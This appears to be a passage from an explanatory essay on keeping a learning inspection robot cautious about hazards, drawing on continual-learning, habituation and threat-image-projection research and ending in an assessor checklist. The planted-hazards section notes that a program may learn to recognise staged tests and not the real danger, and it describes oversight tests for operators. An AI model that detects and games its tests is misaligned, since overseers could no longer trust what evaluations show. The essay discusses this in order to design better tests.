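SafeAdapt instead sets hard limits on the network's parameters. Before retraining, it calculates a range for each parameter within which the network provably chooses a safe move on every square next to a hole. If an update pushes a parameter out of its range, SafeAdapt resets it to the nearest limit. For example, if a parameter of 0.40 may vary by 0.05 and an update raises it to 0.52, SafeAdapt sets it to 0.45. With these limits, every crossing of the first grid stayed safe, and the agents still learned the second grid perfectly.

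The other game in the study shows that testing only normal operation can miss unsafe behavior. Agents had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. After ordinary retraining, every route they took in the first version was still safe, but their choices were unsafe in about 7% of the situations where a wrong move was possible. The agents did not enter those situations on their usual routes, so watching them work would not have revealed these unsafe choices. An assessor should put a copy of the robot's program directly into each dangerous situation after every update.

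SafeAdapt needs a finite list of situations and a complete list of the unsafe actions in each. It cannot protect against a hazard that nobody has listed, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent can still do its job within the limits.

Other methods also have difficulty combining safety, memory and performance. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated robots in changing conditions. One, a two-legged runner with a speed limit, repeatedly lost and regained a leg. A method that combined elastic weight consolidation with a penalty for speeding reduced forgetting and cut the average number of steps over the limit, per visit to each condition, from about 7,400 to 390. But a robot arm trained with the same method to do simple tasks without tipping a coffee mug succeeded in only 14% of attempts, compared with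 89% for a standard agent.

The study measured forgetting as lost reward, so it does not show directly how much the robots forgot about danger. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that researchers have yet to quantify how forgetting depends on the similarity between tasks. An engineer therefore can't assume that an update for a slightly different valve is harmless.

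### When remembering harm pays

Keeping a record of harm is not always an advantage. Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, simulated agents that cannot observe how fast their bodies wear out. In the main example, the body is a floor layer's knee. Some kinds of work pay well but damage the joint, and a pain-like signal rises while the agent does them. The agent can switch to gentler work as long as it still produces enough to keep its job.

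Maass compared several ways of using the same 2,000 simulated knees:

| Agent | Average age when the work ends | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Feels nothing and works at full effort | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Feels the strain but remembers nothing past the day | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Feels the strain and remembers it | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Spares the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

Together, the pain signal and memory added 4.4 years, of which memory accounted for 3.4. The signal fades when the agent stops the damaging work, so an agent without memory soon treats that work as harmless again. The agent without memory went back to the heavy work 6.6 times in an average career, while the agent with memory never did. Sparing the knee from the start gave the longest career but less output, and it required knowing in advance which work was gentlest.

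In a simulated robot that lifts patients, memory had the opposite effect. Without a strain signal, the robot stayed in certified service for about 51 months. Reading the current signal raised this to 323 months, but adding memory reduced it by 34 months. This robot could work out the strain of each activity from its motors, so it didn't need to remember the strain from earlier activities.

Memory helped again in a simulated fleet where each machine had a hidden weakness in one class of work and three incidents destroyed a machine. The fleet lost 15% of its machines with memory and 53% without. Maass also proved, in a simplified model, that a pain signal is worth having only where harm is unpredictable for the individual, easy to avoid and damaging to ignore. A simulated rover did not meet the unpredictability condition because its wear followed directly from its load. Plain caution gained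 it 181 extra months, compared with 196 from reading the current signal.

All of these results come from simulations, but the difference between the knee and the care robot suggests that the inspection robot should remember every harmful touch if it can discover a hazard only by touching the valve. It also suggests that the robot should give today's reading more weight than last month's if a reliable thermometer measures the hazard from a safe distance.

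### Learning fear from examples

An agent can also learn what to fear before anything has harmed it. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has to walk along a pavement to a goal. Stepping into the street ends the attempt but gives the agent no penalty to learn from. The researchers instead gave it 38 short examples of approaching danger and 38 of harmless movement. Whenever the agent's last few views resembled the dangerous examples closely enough, its reward fell.

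The threshold for "closely enough" made a large difference. An agent without fear lasted about 115 steps per attempt, out of a possible 150. An agent with a low threshold, which feared anything faintly similar, lasted 129 steps. One with a high threshold lasted only 108, although it reached the goal more often. Agents rarely succeeded at any setting, so the experiment is better evidence that examples can produce avoidance than that they produce a useful agent.

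An earlier method, which compared single images instead of sequences, did worse still. Its penalty never stopped completely, so the agent, which could reduce its losses by ending each attempt early, lasted only about 61 steps. Designers should make sure that a robot always has a way to end its fear and keep working. Sanchez and colleagues advise against using their method in critical infrastructure, because a badly chosen threshold could create unexpected risks.

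### Testing how quickly the agent learns about harm

In what psychologists call a retardation test, an experimenter compares learning about a familiar stimulus with learning about a new one, as Lubow and Moore did. An assessor can run the same test on a copy of the robot's program.

The assessor first feeds the copy 100 simulated safe visits to valve A and none to valve B, then gives it identical leaks at both and counts how many it takes at each valve before the program requires a slow approach. The robot will already be slow at valve B because that valve is new to it, so its speed there can't be used to measure what it learned from the leaks. The assessor has to read the stored danger estimate instead, or start both valves at the same level of caution without deleting the record of safe visits.

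Under the smoothed Pearce–Hall rule described earlier, the robot needs one leak to become cautious about a new valve but three for a valve with ten safe visits, so it would fail the test. Under the restoration rule above, it needs one leak in both cases. The assessor should repeat the test with ten and with a thousand safe visits, and check again three weeks after the leak in case the old record of safety regains its influence.

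A robot that becomes very cautious after any disturbance would also pass, so the test must include harmless events, such as steam from a neighbouring pipe. If these trigger as much caution as a leak, the robot isn't distinguishing dangerous events from harmless ones.

### Changing what the agent has got used to

Another useful test is to change one thing, such as the pressure or the paint, after the robot has relaxed. If a rise in pressure does not bring back its caution, the log should show whether the sensor missed the rise or the program registered it and carried on, because the two faults need different repairs.

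People often fail this test after repeated exposure. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, describe an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same computer message many times in quick succession. When its content changed, only 14% noticed at once. In a later experiment, showing the message more often cut the proportion who noticed to a third. A test early in an operator's shift could therefore give a much better result than one after fifty routine requests.

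### Planted hazards

Real dangers may be too rare to show whether anyone would notice them. Airports have this problem with bombs in baggage, and people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that a message then tells the screener whether they found or missed the added image. If the screener raises an alarm when the machine has added nothing, a message says so.

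The planted images let airports measure a miss rate they otherwise could not. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports that screeners at a European airport missed 11.7% of these images. But roughly one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to the rest of the tray. In a test with 83 screeners, poor alignment made the threats easier to find. The researchers estimated that without poor alignment, the airport's miss rate would rise to 12.8%.

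That is a small error, but a computer program could find it much easier to tell that a hazard was planted. If every planted leak begins exactly on the hour or has no background noise, the robot may learn to recognise the test instead of the danger. Engineers can reduce this risk by mixing a recording of a real hiss into the microphone signal at varied times and valves. The robot should not count planted leaks when it estimates the hazard rate.

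Operators need the same test. The plant could occasionally insert a dangerous request among the robot's real ones and block the action if the operator approves it. Anthropic used this approach when it hid dangerous commands among its testers' permission requests.

The number of planted requests limits how low a miss rate the test can establish. If an operator catches all of 20, the miss rate could still be as high as 14% by the zero-failure formula. To rule out a miss rate above 5%, the operator would have to catch 59 in a row, which takes more than a year at one a week. The operator may also be more alert while tests are frequent, so the result applies only as long as the frequent tests continue.

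### Warnings that change their appearance

A designer can also slow the operator's habituation. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, but dropped less when the warning's appearance changed.

Vance and colleagues tested whether such changes also affect what people do. In a three-week experiment, 102 students downloaded phone apps from a shop the researchers created. Before each download, a message listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers told the students to reject any app with one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos. Some students always saw the same message design, while others saw designs that varied in colour, symbols and movement.

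Both groups began by rejecting 87% of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, they rejected 55% with the fixed design and 76% with the changing one. Changing the design therefore cut the share of dangerous apps that students accepted from 45% to 24%. Students did somewhat better after at least a day without warnings, but changing the design did not increase this recovery.

Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Students who installed a dangerous app suffered no harm, so some may have decided that the warnings were false. A new colour would not correct that belief. Three weeks is too short to show whether operators would eventually ignore changing warnings as well.

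The robot's operator should see the most striking designs only with requests that could cause serious harm. Asking the operator fewer routine questions would help more directly.

### A checklist for an assessor

1. Ask to see the robot's caution, its estimate of danger and its learning rate as separate values. If the engineers can't separate them, judge the robot by its behaviour in tests.
2. Run a copy of the program through a simulated month without visits. It should return to slow approaches, and a few safe visits should not be enough to relax it again.
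3. Trigger a serious alarm near a trusted valve. The robot should slow down at every valve that could share the cause, and keep its camera and other sensors working while it diagnoses the alarm.
4. After each software update, replay every recorded leak and near miss, starting from the readings before the event. Include dangerous situations that the robot doesn't meet on its normal route. One lost safe response is enough to fail the update.
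5. Compare a familiar valve with a new one in the retardation test. The familiar valve should not need more leaks to restore caution, either the next day or three weeks later.
6. Change one dangerous condition and one harmless detail at a trusted valve. Only the dangerous change should slow the robot.
7. Plant hazards for both the robot and its operator, and report the number of tests with the miss rate. Ask someone who did not design the fakes to try to tell them from real events.
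8. Divide the hours lost to restored caution by the number of genuine alarms. If the result exceeds the damage that the caution prevents, improve the detector or narrow the group of valves it affects.
9. Find out who can switch these safeguards off, and how often anyone did so in the past year.
10. Agree before testing what happens after a failure. The simplest rule is that the robot approaches slowly everywhere until it passes again.
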